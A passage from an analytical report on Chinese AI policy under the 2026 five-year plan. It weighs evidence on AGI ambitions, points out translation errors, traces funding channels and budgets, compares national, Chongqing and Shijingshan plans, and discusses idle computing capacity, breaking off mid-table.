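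The Jamestown analysis is still the fullest case that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. The city of Beijing and two ministries backed a research institute for general AI in 2020. In 2023 the city issued measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided the subject into fields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. The analysis also warns against reading the state's interest in everyday applications as indifference to AGI. Leaders want the growth and public support that applications bring, as well as the control of the technology that comes from research.

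That warning is sound, but the analysis then counts too much as evidence of AGI ambitions, including the industry ministry's plans for general-purpose large models and the AI Plus goals for devices and agents. A phone with a built-in assistant would count towards those goals, whatever anyone believed about human-level AI.

People who base their argument on the cautious verb "explore" in Chapter 12 tend to overlook a passage in Box 8. EUCLERA's translation has the state "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", in an entry listed under brain science rather than AI. "Build" is firmer than "explore", so they have to account for it. But the entry is one item in a long research list, and it has no date or budget.

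The argument that China isn't racing toward AGI rests mainly on what the planners left out. Costigan noted that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI, so it is a goal in the five-year plan but not in the plan for the year. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* (2026), one participant argued that the clause would commit state resources because a five-year plan usually affects the promotion of provincial leaders. Some targets do affect promotions, but the plan has no indicator for AGI on which a governor could be graded. Another participant thought that the drafters didn't understand AGI because they gave it only half a sentence, but they may equally have understood it and doubted that it was close.

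Trivium suggested that "exploring" might show doubt about whether making current models ever larger is the only route to more general AI. That reading is possible, but the English plural "paths" doesn't support it, because the Chinese noun is the same in singular and plural.

Official language later in 2026 gave more weight to other topics. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) highlighted open source and AI as a public good in its account of Xi's speech at the July World AI Conference. An August article in China Electronics News put applications at the core of AI Plus. Neither text defines the disputed term. A state document that set a goal for AGI, or named a body to pursue it, would be much better evidence than another speech.

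The term in the 2026 Outline probably means AGI, or something close to it, and the state treats AGI as a subject for research. The text gives no sign of a national race. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced that AGI decides everything.

None of this reveals much about what Chinese laboratories are building. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers discuss AGI less than American ones do, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive. But Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and a company, MiniMax, that reported in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Americans would call this work a step towards AI that improves itself, but neither organisation did, and the institute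 presented its research as part of AI Plus. A search of Chinese documents for "AGI" would therefore miss some of the most relevant work.

### Checking a translation

Most of EUCLERA's translation is serviceable, but it mishandles the word "actively" in two places. The translators have the state "actively exploring" general AI, though the Chinese has no "actively" there. In the next chapter of the original, officials are to actively explore using digital technology to improve local medical care and make education fairer, but the translators left the word out. Someone comparing the two passages in English would conclude that Beijing is keener on general AI than on these local services, when the Chinese wording suggests the opposite.

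The tenfold error in the energy target is easier to catch. The Chinese text has 58 *yi*, and a *yi* is a hundred million, so the 5.8 billion tonnes in Chapter 3 is right and the 58 billion in Box 1 is wrong. A reader who doesn't know Chinese could have worked this out, because 58 billion tonnes is well over twice the energy the world uses in a year. Checking the growth rate wouldn't have helped, because the translators made the same mistake with the 2025 figure, so the increase is a believable 13% either way.

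Inconsistent translation makes searches of the English text unreliable. The phrase *zizhu kekong*, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", is central to Chinese policy on chips and software. EUCLERA translates it as "independent, controllable" in the chapter on computing power but as "self-supporting and risk-resilient" in a heading about supply chains. A search for "controllable" would find the first and miss the second. Other wording can mislead. The title of Chapter 10 gives companies a "dominant position" in innovation, which sounds like a term from competition law, but the Chinese means only that they are the main actors.

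A reader can avoid these traps without reading the whole plan in Chinese. To rely on a particular sentence, they can find it in the original by chapter and section, then check the verb, any adverb before it and the unit after any number.

### Reading by machine

Some researchers have used software to look for changes in official language. The best-known attempt is the Policy Change Index, which Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong introduced in *Reading China* (2018). They analyzed the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, because its editors follow the leadership's priorities when they choose what goes on the front page.

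Chan and Zhong's program is trained on several years of articles and learns to predict from the text which ones ran on the front page. It then makes the same prediction for the following quarter's articles. If the editors' priorities haven't changed, its predictions should be about as accurate as before. But if stories about steel had usually run on the front page and stories about computing inside, and the editors then swapped them, the program would start making mistakes. Chan and Zhong use the size of the change in its performance as their index, and treat a jump as a sign that policy is about to change.

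They tested the index on a historical series beginning in 1951 and found that it picked up turning points such as the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978. This is encouraging, but detecting known events is easier than forecasting. China has had few changes on that scale, and a researcher who already knows the dates can usually find a reason for a jump in the index. The index also shows only that priorities have moved, so a person still has to read the misplaced articles to find out in which direction.

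Chan and Zhong later trained a model on the newspaper's coverage of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and applied it to the newspaper's coverage of the 2019 Hong Kong protests to estimate how close the authorities were to a crackdown. Because the model was trained on only one earlier case, it could measure how much the 2019 coverage resembled that of 1989, but it could hardly establish how often such a resemblance is followed by force.

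Neither method transfers easily to five-year plans, because a newspaper supplies thousands of articles a year and a front page to predict, while a plan comes out twice a decade. Simpler software is more useful. A program that compares the Outline with the AI Plus Opinions could list every copied sentence, omission and changed verb in seconds, and do the same for the provincial plans. It would also flag many changes that a drafter made only to avoid repeating a word, so a person would still have to check the list.

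## Checking stated priorities against money

A ministry can easily add a phrase to a plan, but extra money usually has to come from another programme. Spending is therefore a better test of a priority than wording, especially when money is short. China's general public revenue fell by 1.7% in 2025 and national spending grew by only 1%, according to the *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) by China's Ministry of Finance. Central spending on science and technology grew by 7.1%, so the leadership was willing to favour science in a tight year.

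The lack of a budget line is weaker evidence. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that market data can understate what China's government can mobilise. When the government wanted power lines from the west of the country to the east, state-owned companies paid for them and eastern provinces had to take the electricity. The paper uses a few well-documented cases, so it can't show how often such orders succeed. But state telecoms companies could build computing networks in the same way, and much of the cost would then be in their accounts rather than in the government's budget.

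### How the money reaches AI

The figures below can't be added together, because they mix grants, loans, discounts and hopes. Most also cover far more than AI.

| Channel | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Central science budget | 387.7 billion yuan in 2025; 426.4 billion for 2026 | Spent; budgeted |
| National venture fund | About 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Hoped for |
| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan (2024) | Committed by shareholders |
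| Loans to small and medium technology firms | 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025 | Lent, to be repaid |
| Extra tax deduction for research | 100% of the cost; 120% for chip companies | In force; cost depends on claims |
| Price advantage for domestic products | 20% | In force since January 2026 |
| Cheap power for data centres with Chinese chips | Up to half off | Reported by the press |
| Compute vouchers | 600 million yuan in Shanghai (2025) | Announced |
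| National network of AI data centres | About $295 billion over five years | Draft |

The science budget is the easiest of these to check. The finance ministry proposes it, the legislature approves it in March, and a year later the ministry reports what the government spent. The 2026 budget is 10% higher than actual spending in 2025. That is the fastest growth of any major category, against an average of 5.5%, as Wang (2026) reported in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*. But the government spent only 97.4% of its science budget in 2025. If it underspends by the same share in 2026, spending will grow by about 7%, no faster than in 2025.

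Within that budget, spending on basic research is to grow by 16.3%. CGTN (2026) reported that the main fund of the National Natural Science Foundation, which awards competitive research grants, has increased by 6.09% to 41.86 billion yuan. Other recipients must therefore be getting much larger increases. Some of the money may be going to national laboratories, which the finance ministry promises to back fully.

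None of this shows how much money goes to AI. CSIS's *Making sense of China's government budget* explains that Chinese budget reports break down only a handful of central categories. Science is one undivided line. The 2026 report says the government will foster embodied AI and 6G but gives no sum for either.

State investment funds often attract bigger headlines. A government body puts in some capital, raises the rest from other investors and buys shares in companies. Gruzer writes that the national venture fund for AI, robotics and other new technologies "aims to attract" about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but in her summary she lists a 1 trillion yuan fund as part of "major state investment". Spread evenly, that would be 50 billion yuan a year from all investors, for all the technologies. In its report, the finance ministry promises to speed up the fund's investments but doesn't say how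 much money the fund has.

The third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, is a firmer commitment. Its shareholders, who include the finance ministry and large state banks, have pledged 344 billion yuan of capital. But the money counts as spending only when the fund buys a stake in a chip maker.

The state's support through bank lending is much smaller than the loans themselves, because borrowers have to pay them back. The 3.63 trillion yuan of lending that Paul Triolo cited in DigiChina is more than nine times what the central government spent on science in 2025, but the subsidy is only the interest that banks forgo. If banks charged these firms one percentage point less than other borrowers of equal risk, the subsidy would be about 36 billion yuan a year. The central government also put 500 billion yuan from special bonds into the large state banks in 2025, with another 300 billion planned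 for 2026, though that money supports every kind of loan.

Tax deductions leave the choice of research to companies. Under rules from 2023, a firm that spends 100 yuan on research can deduct 200 yuan from its taxable profit. At the standard 25% tax rate, the extra 100 yuan deducted saves it 25 yuan. Qualifying chip companies can deduct 220 yuan until the end of 2027, which raises the saving to 30 yuan. A company with no profit gets nothing at first, so the deduction helps Alibaba sooner than a loss-making model developer.

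Compute vouchers cover part of a firm's bill for rented processors. Cities run the schemes and pay only when a firm redeems a voucher. Shanghai's 600 million yuan in vouchers is useful to start-ups but tiny compared with the chip fund.

The largest figure directly linked to AI, $295bn, comes from a plan that is still a draft. In June 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials were preparing a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres, in which 80% of the technology would be Chinese. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the same draft a week later, so it doesn't make the spending any more certain.

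The government has at least adopted a related plan for electricity. DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026) reported that the energy plan released in June is the first to include AI's power demand in national energy strategy. More spending on computing may not produce more useful capacity, given the worries about overbuilding that Chen (2026) described in *Backlash vs boom*.

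### From "self-reliant and controllable" to a cheaper power bill

In the DigiChina collection, Charles Sun argued that the Outline's call for "self-reliant and controllable" hardware and software, together with its passages on government purchasing, authorises subsidies and buying rules that make it cheapest for companies to do what the state wants.

The 20% price advantage is the clearest of those rules. When a Chinese-made product competes with a foreign one, officials take 20% off the Chinese bid before comparing prices. If a foreign server costs 100,000 yuan and a Chinese one costs 120,000, the Chinese bid counts as 96,000 and wins on price. The state still pays the full 120,000, which is 20,000 more than the foreign server would have cost. The Chinese product can cost up to 25% more and still win, as Zhou notes in *New Procurement Rules Favor "Made in China"*. If the Chinese product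 is already cheaper, the rule doesn't change which bid wins on price.

For AI chips, the rule is weaker than it sounds. Under the notice from the State Council's General Office, whether a product is "domestic" depends on where it is made, and foreign-owned factories in China qualify on equal terms. The finance ministry has five years to set minimum shares of Chinese components, followed by transition periods of three to five years, so some products might not face a binding minimum until about 2035. Until then, a product qualifies if its parts are turned into a new product in China. The notice lists assembly among the processes that can count, so a server that a Chinese factory builds around an American processor could qualify, though Zhou writes that mere assembly doesn't suffice.

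In an August 2026 bid on Beijing's public procurement site, for example, a supplier declared two models of GPU server (GPUs are the processors that most AI runs on) and a Huawei network switch to be domestic products. It left the share of Chinese components blank, as the rules allow for now. Buyers must accept such a declaration without asking for more proof, although a false one is punishable. The servers may well contain Chinese processors, but the paperwork doesn't establish that.

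The power discounts target chips much more directly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the discounts and that data centres with foreign chips don't qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, the discounted price is about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and additional cash incentives could cover a data centre's running costs for about a year. These details come from unnamed sources, and no official total seems to exist.

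Trivium China (2025) quoted the newspaper's explanation that technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of using Chinese chips, most of which need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. At half price, a data centre can use up to twice as much electricity before its bill is higher than that of a competitor paying full price. The discount doesn't cover the cost of rewriting software for a different chip. Still, officials responded to the complaints by subsidising electricity when they could have let the companies go back to Nvidia. This is better evidence of commitment than the phrase in the Outline.

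It is less clear that the phrase led to the payments. The finance ministry published a draft of the price advantage in December 2024, when Chen reported on it. The State Council's General Office issued the final notice in September 2025, and the power discounts were in the news by November. The legislature did not approve the Outline until March 2026. Sun called the price advantage "proposed", though it had been in force since January. "Authorise" is therefore too strong a word for the Outline, which gave officials a reason to continue existing measures under a slogan much older than the plan.

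The three companies Sun discusses responded to different things. He wrote that the subsidies make Alibaba's combination of its own chips, cloud services and models more competitive on cost. That is plausible, but Alibaba was designing AI chips years before these subsidies. Zhipu was under pressure from public customers, who in effect required Chinese chips. Such a requirement matters more than a 20% advantage, because a supplier that doesn't meet it can't compete at any price. Sun doesn't connect DeepSeek's open releases to any payment. So the case that subsidies influenced companies is strongest for decisions about which chips to put in a data centre and where to build it, though American restrictions also push companies towards Chinese chips.

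Sun ended by asking what happens if the technology the subsidies favour turns out to be a poor choice. Local governments would then have paid for years of electricity to run chips that companies didn't want. The discounts may not last that long. The finance ministry complains that local governments keep offering irregular subsidies to attract investment, and plans a list of forbidden ones. Nothing suggests the power discounts will be on the list, but provinces can no longer assume that Beijing will tolerate every incentive they offer.

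### Why totals mislead

Much of a fund's announced size is money that its sponsors hope to raise from other investors. Chinese announcements often call these investors "social capital", which English reports tend to translate as "private capital". These investors are often state-owned companies or state banks. An announcement can therefore overstate the cash available and understate the state's share of it.

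Adding central and local figures together can count the same yuan twice. In 2025, central spending was 14.5 trillion yuan and local spending was 24.4 trillion, which add up to 38.9 trillion. National spending was only 28.7 trillion, because the central figure included 10.2 trillion in transfers to local governments, which then spent the money. The finance ministry removes this overlap from its national total, but a journalist who adds up AI funds from press releases probably won't correct for it.

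Funds make the problem worse because they invest in each other. Suppose a central fund of 10 billion yuan puts all its money into a provincial fund of 25 billion, which then puts 10 billion into a city fund of 20 billion. The three announcements add up to 55 billion yuan, but investors have supplied only 35 billion. Something similar happened in January 2025, when the government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan with the third chip fund as its main investor. Adding the AI fund to the chip fund's 344 billion counts most of the AI fund's money twice.

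The central budget alone, by contrast, understates government spending on science. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* points out that central spending targets leave out local budgets. Government spending on science at all levels came to 5.4 trillion yuan from 2021 to 2025, about 1.1 trillion a year, and the central government's share is around a third of that. Local governments' income from land sales has been falling, so their promises are less certain than Beijing's.

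Finally, some of the spending would have happened without the state. A company that had already decided to spend 1 billion yuan on research still gets the tax deduction. A bank may count a loan to a profitable chip maker towards its technology target even though it would have made the loan anyway. To measure a policy's effect, a researcher needs to compare companies that received support with similar ones that didn't, which is hard when officials choose the recipients.

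### Where government venture money went

The best evidence on one of these channels comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024). Beraja, Peng and colleagues combined two commercial investment databases with China's company register to trace investments by 1,863 government funds. These funds sent 73% of their investment through other funds, so the researchers followed shareholdings through as many as four layers to reach a company that made something. They linked more than 90% of the money to such companies, which avoids most of the double counting.

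The government funds had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023 they invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. Beraja and colleagues defined AI broadly. They searched firms' registered business descriptions for terms such as "big data" and "automation", and about 1.4 million firms matched. Much of the $184 billion therefore went to companies that few people would call AI developers today.

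AI firms received 23% of the government funds' investment and 21% of private funds' investment, a surprisingly small difference given that the State Council had made AI a national priority in 2017. Government funds seem to have invested mostly in the same sectors as private investors, so the size of their AI holdings is only weak evidence of a special political commitment.

Private and government funds differed more in which firms they chose. Private funds clustered in rich coastal regions, while government funds were spread across the country. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had on average produced three times as much software as government-backed ones. Afterwards the government-backed firms grew faster, raising their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023.

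Growth rates make firms that start small look better, though. A firm that goes from two programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many programs. Firms with private backing still had more programs in total at the end. We also can't tell from a count of programs whether anyone used them.

The government and private investors both funded 4,115 AI firms, and in about 71% of cases the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had arrived through another fund. This was especially true of firms with little software to show. Beraja and colleagues interpret this to mean that private investors take the government's choice as a sign that a firm suits coming policy.

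The pattern fits that interpretation, but it doesn't prove that government money attracted private money. Government funds may invest in companies earlier, and some are instructed to. Officials may also pick firms that private investors would have found a year later. Beraja and colleagues warn of corruption and say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the cost. The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* notes that American critics also point to waste and corruption in the earlier chip funds, but argues that China has since changed its approach.

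The study also shows that governments set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 a year after that, as the economy slowed and rules tightened. A new fund is harder to create now, so it is a slightly better sign of priority than it was in 2016.

### What gets the most money

Chips rank first by the amount of money the state has committed to a named technology. The third chip fund is more than five times the size of the national AI fund and supplied some of that fund's capital. Chip companies also get a larger tax deduction than other firms, and the power discounts help create customers for them. This ranking matches the Outline, whose most forceful wording also covers chips.

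Spending on computing could overtake spending on chips if the government adopts the $295 billion plan. That would be about $59 billion a year, nearly as much as the central science budget for 2026. Since 80% of the technology would be Chinese, much of the money would still go to Chinese chip makers.

Basic research has the fastest growth and the most reliable figures, but AI shares that money with every other science. Application seems to get the least dedicated funding. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. The 200 billion yuan of bonds for equipment upgrades in 2026 may pay for some intelligent machinery, but also for a lot of ordinary machinery. Low spending on application doesn't mean that officials care little about AI Plus, because factories that save money with AI have their own reason to pay for it, while companies have no such reason to buy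 slower chips.

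## Following the plan into ministries, provinces and cities

AI Plus has little money of its own, so its progress depends on ministries, provinces and cities adopting it in their own plans. Their documents are therefore useful for judging whether officials intend to act on a national priority. Officials who do have to choose particular industries, districts and dates, so a plan that only copies the national wording may be meant just to show loyalty.

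### How AI Plus changes on the way down

The State Council's AI Plus Opinions aim for more than 90% adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030. The "AI + Manufacturing" Opinions from MIIT apply the programme to factories without repeating that figure. Their targets for 2027 are three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing, 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 industrial datasets and 500 typical uses, as well as the 1,000 example firms. These targets are better than the 90% figure because officials can count them. But MIIT picks the example firms and probably decides which agents are advanced, so it is unlikely to miss its own targets.

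An appendix is more informative than the numbers, because it goes through manufacturing one industry at a time. In shipbuilding, it singles out cutting, welding, spraying and logistics for upgrading, so an outsider could visit a shipyard in 2028 and see whether any of them had been upgraded. In cement, it calls for models that control the kiln and predict the strength of the product.

The electronics plan that MIIT and the NDRC issued on 15 September 2026 covers the hardware. It has 17 tasks and nine projects, and puts chips first among the industry's foundations, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The plan aims for the industry's larger firms to have annual revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan by 2030, about 10 trillion more than now. Their revenue grew by 18.5% in the first half of 2026. Even if it reaches only 20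 trillion yuan this year, growth of less than 11% a year would then be enough to meet the target, which therefore looks cautious.

The ministries have gone further than the Outline on very large computing clusters. The Outline promised only to study whether to build them. Yicai Global's *China Sets USD4.5 Trillion Revenue Goal for Electronic Information Manufacturing by 2030* (2026) reports that the electronics plan, issued six months later, supports clusters with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. MIIT's five-year plan for information and communications, from the same month, calls for the orderly deployment of clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more, which is a firmer commitment than "support". When the wording becomes firmer at a lower level, officials have probably moved from discussing a project to preparing it.

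Local governments also replace national goals with ones that benefit them more. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025), a plan for smart devices, cites AI Plus in its opening line. Its targets for 2027 are an industry worth more than 300 billion yuan and at least 10 million each of AI computers, AI phones and other new AI devices. These are targets for making devices, while the State Council's goal was for using them. A city has good reason to prefer production, since factories bring it jobs and tax revenue, while its residents can use phones made anywhere. But Chongqing already reports output of 10.6 million AI computers, and the two cities can't both count on the same buyers.

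| Level | Document | Main numbers for spreading AI |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | AI Plus Opinions, August 2025 | 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| Ministry | "AI + Manufacturing" Opinions, January 2026 | 1,000 agents, 500 uses and 1,000 example firms by 2027 |
| Municipality | Chongqing's AI plan, July 2026 | 90% adoption, 200 broad uses and 1,000 AI firms by 2030 |
| District | Draft AI plan for Shijingshan, Beijing, July 2026 | None |

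### What Chongqing changed before publication

Chongqing's planners asked for comments on a draft in May 2026, and the Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued the final version on 31 July. Comparing it with the draft on the government's website shows which promises officials left in.

| Indicator | Draft: 2025 figure and 2030 target | Final: 2025 figure and 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | 21.1 billion yuan; 50 billion | Dropped |
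| Core "intelligent economy" | About 2% of GDP; 4% | Blank; 250 billion yuan |
| AI firms | 89; 200 | 392; 1,000 |
| High-quality datasets | 340; 5,000 | 85; 5,000 |
| Broad uses of AI ("comprehensive scenarios") | 100; 300 | 30; 200 |
| Adoption of AI devices, agents and the like | Blank; 90% | Blank; 90% |
| Industry agents | Blank; 5,000 | Dropped |
| Chinese share of core AI hardware and software | Blank; 60%, binding | Dropped |

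The headline industry figure grew fivefold, from 50 billion to 250 billion yuan, mainly because officials changed what it measures. The "intelligent economy" is a much wider category than the AI industry. The draft estimated that it already supplied about 2% of Chongqing's GDP of roughly 3.2 trillion yuan. That is some 64 billion yuan of value added, three times the draft's figure for the whole core AI industry. The draft also put AI's "core and related" industries at more than 200 billion yuan. If the intelligent economy covers roughly the same firms as those industries, Chongqing would need to expand it by only about a quarter in five years. No one can check this yet, because the final plan leaves the 2025 figure blank, with statistics on the intelligent economy to be set up later.

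Some of the 2025 figures changed too, although the year was already over, so officials must have recounted or changed their definitions. The number of AI firms more than quadrupled. For datasets, they cut the starting figure by three-quarters but kept the target of 5,000, which suggests they chose a round number instead of projecting from what the city had. MIIT's target for the whole country is 100 industrial datasets by 2027. Chongqing's total also covers fields such as health and court cases, but the city and the ministry almost certainly define a dataset differently.

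The most important cut is the binding 60% target for Chinese-made hardware and software. The final plan still calls for closer matching of Chinese chips with Chinese models and software, though without a number, so the cut does not show that Chongqing has lost interest in self-reliance. The plan gives no reason for the change. Officials may have realised that they control their own purchases but not those of private companies. They may also have worried about foreign reactions, or found the share impossible to measure.

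Two binding indicators remain in the final table. At most 5% of the information in training data may be illegal, and at least 90% of what a model generates must pass a content check. Both thresholds also appear in the national security standard for generative AI services, so the city has made few new binding commitments. The final version also adds a note below the table describing every indicator as guidance for development and a reference for policy.

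Officials also made the plan more modest in places, cutting the number of "AI+" farms from 50 to five and removing a 2035 goal of 100 billion yuan for the core industry. They made it less candid by removing an opening chapter that described weaknesses in algorithms, basic software and advanced chips.

The emphasis also shifted towards research, which opens the final text, whereas the draft opened with applications. The order of chapters alone would be weak evidence, but the title also changed from "AI Plus" to "AI", and the indicators were reordered in the same direction. The final text repeats the Outline's promise to explore paths to general AI, then goes further by assigning a local institute to work on technology that can generalise across fields and teach itself. Chongqing's leaders seem to want a reputation for inventing AI, though Beijing's programme is mostly about using it.

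### A district without numbers

Shijingshan, a district of roughly half a million people in western Beijing, grew up around a giant steelworks that has since closed. In July 2026, the district's science and technology commission published a draft AI plan for comment. The draft uses five of the six AI Plus fields as headings. It also offers vouchers for computing and data, and support for one-person companies, in which a single founder relies on AI for most of the work.

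Shijingshan's draft has no numerical targets, not even the 90%. Its numbered boxes start at Box 2, and in Chongqing's plan Box 1 is the table of indicators, so Shijingshan's officials most likely have a table but removed it before publishing the draft. If so, a missing target may mean only that the district doesn't want outsiders to check it.

The specific projects are better evidence of what the district will do. Officials want to expand a centre that collects training data for humanoid robots, build an "AI underground corridor" with interactive art, and use AI in the old steelworks park and a cluster of science-fiction and games companies. Few other districts could use these paragraphs unchanged, but the sections on smart elderly care and automated government counters would fit almost any district in China.

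District leaders would run the work through a "chain chief" system, in which a senior official takes charge of one industry and its suppliers. That official can settle disputes between departments, and also has a reason to want every part of the industry inside the district.

### Why officials copy national goals

Chongqing's officials gain something by repeating the 90% goal and risk very little. The NDRC compares provincial outlines with the national one, and progress on the plan counts in officials' evaluations, so they could have to explain leaving the goal out. If they include it, it would be hard to show that they missed it, because nobody has measured the starting point or said how to measure the result.

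Local governments also hope for money and titles from the central government. In its plan, Chongqing promises to seek support from national AI vouchers and compete for the role of regional node in the national computing network. The city already has one such title, as the site of a national pilot base for AI in human resources services. An application for another is presumably easier to defend if the city's plan uses the same terms as the ministry's.

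The best evidence on promotion comes from *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021). Chinese ministries often test a policy in a few places, called experimental points, before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these trials, which 98 central bodies started between 1980 and 2020.

More than 80% of the trials took place in areas that were better off than average. Rich cities have the staff to test something difficult, but Wang and Yang found that good experimental design couldn't fully justify the pattern. They traced nearly half of it to officials' incentives. The prospect of promotion had a stronger effect on local leaders who were far from retirement and had room to rise, and ministers' political ties influenced which places they picked.

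Local leaders then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. Wang and Yang compared spending in the policy's field with spending in other fields, in places with and without the trial. Local governments spent almost 5% more on the relevant field during a trial, and leaders with stronger career incentives added more. The extra spending disappeared when the policy went national. A policy could therefore work well in a trial but disappoint when extended to other cities, even if it hadn't changed.

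The central government doesn't fully correct for this. When a trial city happened to receive a windfall from land sales, the policy was more likely to be adopted nationally, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Wang and Yang's 2025 version, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, keeps these conclusions. The trials cover all kinds of policy and end before AI Plus, so they can't show how an AI pilot base will turn out. They still give good reason to discount success stories from cities that volunteered. Failures are also hard to find, because ministries usually let an unsuccessful trial fade away without cancelling it.

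Local governments do more than copy central policy. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to sort and code 3 million central, provincial and municipal documents from 2000 to 2022. Local governments drive most industrial policymaking, according to SCCEI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, a Stanford summary of the work. But Fang and colleagues found that after 2013, central policies became broader and stronger, and local governments complied with them more closely. They also linked industrial policy to badly located investment and overcapacity.

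Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, tracked how individual policies spread between 2004 and 2020. They found that 82% of the policies in local governments' portfolios began as local initiatives, and most of those spread only from one locality to another. So when two cities use the same phrase, one may have copied the other. Computing vouchers seem to have moved up from a city to a ministry and then down to other local governments. Shanghai announced its scheme in 2025, MIIT then encouraged local governments to offer vouchers, and Chongqing and Shijingshan both include them in their 2026 texts.

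Luo and colleagues also found that industrial policies from the centre tended to fit local conditions poorly and did less for industrial growth. Competition among local officials distorted the spread of policies too, but the researchers estimate that the economic costs of centralisation clearly outweighed its benefits. In a February 2026 summary, they argue that the shift towards central control after 2013 has reduced local adaptation. If they are right, a city that edits the national goal heavily, as Chongqing did, may be a better sign for AI Plus than one that copies it word for word.

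### Computing capacity built to meet a target

Local officials can waste money when they copy an expensive goal, as they did with data centres. Kendra Schaefer described in DigiChina how they raced to build them, partly to satisfy national performance indicators. A mayor gets credit for capacity on the day the machines are installed, but may have moved on before it becomes clear whether anyone will rent them. Small sites add to the waste, because a company that needs 3,000 linked chips to train a model can't use three separate centres with 1,000 each.

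In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported, citing two Chinese outlets, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. The figure had no clear method, but the leadership was worried too. At a conference on urban policy that July, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop industries in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The State Council issued the AI Plus Opinions the next month. Xi's question is consistent with the Opinions if he was complaining about everyone building an AI industry and the Opinions were mainly about everyone using AI, but local officials have an obvious reason to blur that distinction.

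Chongqing's plan suggests they still do. It supports clusters of robot and other embodied-AI companies in 14 of the municipality's districts and development zones, and smart-car clusters in 12. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai outlines software and information services plan through 2030* (2026) describes a more careful approach, with AI for finance in Hongkou, car software in Jiading and AI chips in Zhangjiang. Taking Xi's question seriously means telling some districts that they won't get a given industry, and Shanghai comes closer to doing this.

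In response, the Outline proposes to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction" of computing facilities. Schaefer sees this as the central government taking back control over where capacity is built. Preventing another thousand-chip centre in a county with no customers is an easy gain. But given Luo and colleagues' findings, central planners may also stop some centres that local firms would have used.

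Beijing plans to build more computing capacity. The Outline gives no number, but MIIT's information and communications plan sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of "intelligent" computing by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, which requires growth of about 44% a year. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reported the target in English.

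China had already reached 2,185 exaflops by the end of June 2026, up 37% in six months, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Growth of a little under 40% a year would now be enough to meet the national target. Chongqing's target is a fivefold increase, to 150 exaflops, which would slightly reduce its share of the national total.

The national figure has two weaknesses. A typical AI chip does about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and MIIT's table doesn't specify which to count. In the same table, telecoms and large internet companies invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure over the five years, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five. A sixfold increase in computing would then depend on much cheaper chips, a large shift of money from phone networks to data centres, or construction by other investors.

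None of the plan's 13 indicators measures how much of the computing capacity is used. The plan calls for better monitoring and matching of supply with demand to raise utilisation, but officials will report progress on the indicators. It also calls for building "moderately ahead" of demand, so some idle capacity is intentional. That makes sense for a road or a fibre-optic cable, which will still be useful in ten years. It is riskier for AI chips, because newer ones can make them uneconomic within a few years.

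The old reports of idle machines may be out of date. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) covered a September report that found AI agents were exponentially increasing demand for computing. Inspur, one of the two companies behind the report, sells servers and benefits from that conclusion. But agents do use far more computing than a simple chatbot, so it is believable that demand is rising. Small centres with incompatible chips could still stand idle while large clusters are full.

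In September, MIIT announced that it monitors computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). It should now be able to publish regular utilisation figures by province, which would show whether orderly construction is working. If it publishes only the total number of exaflops, local officials will have the same incentive as before.

### Why local targets don't add up

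In theory, an outsider could check a national industry goal by adding up the provincial ones. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua. The local targets below look as if they could be added together and compared with that figure.

| Target | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
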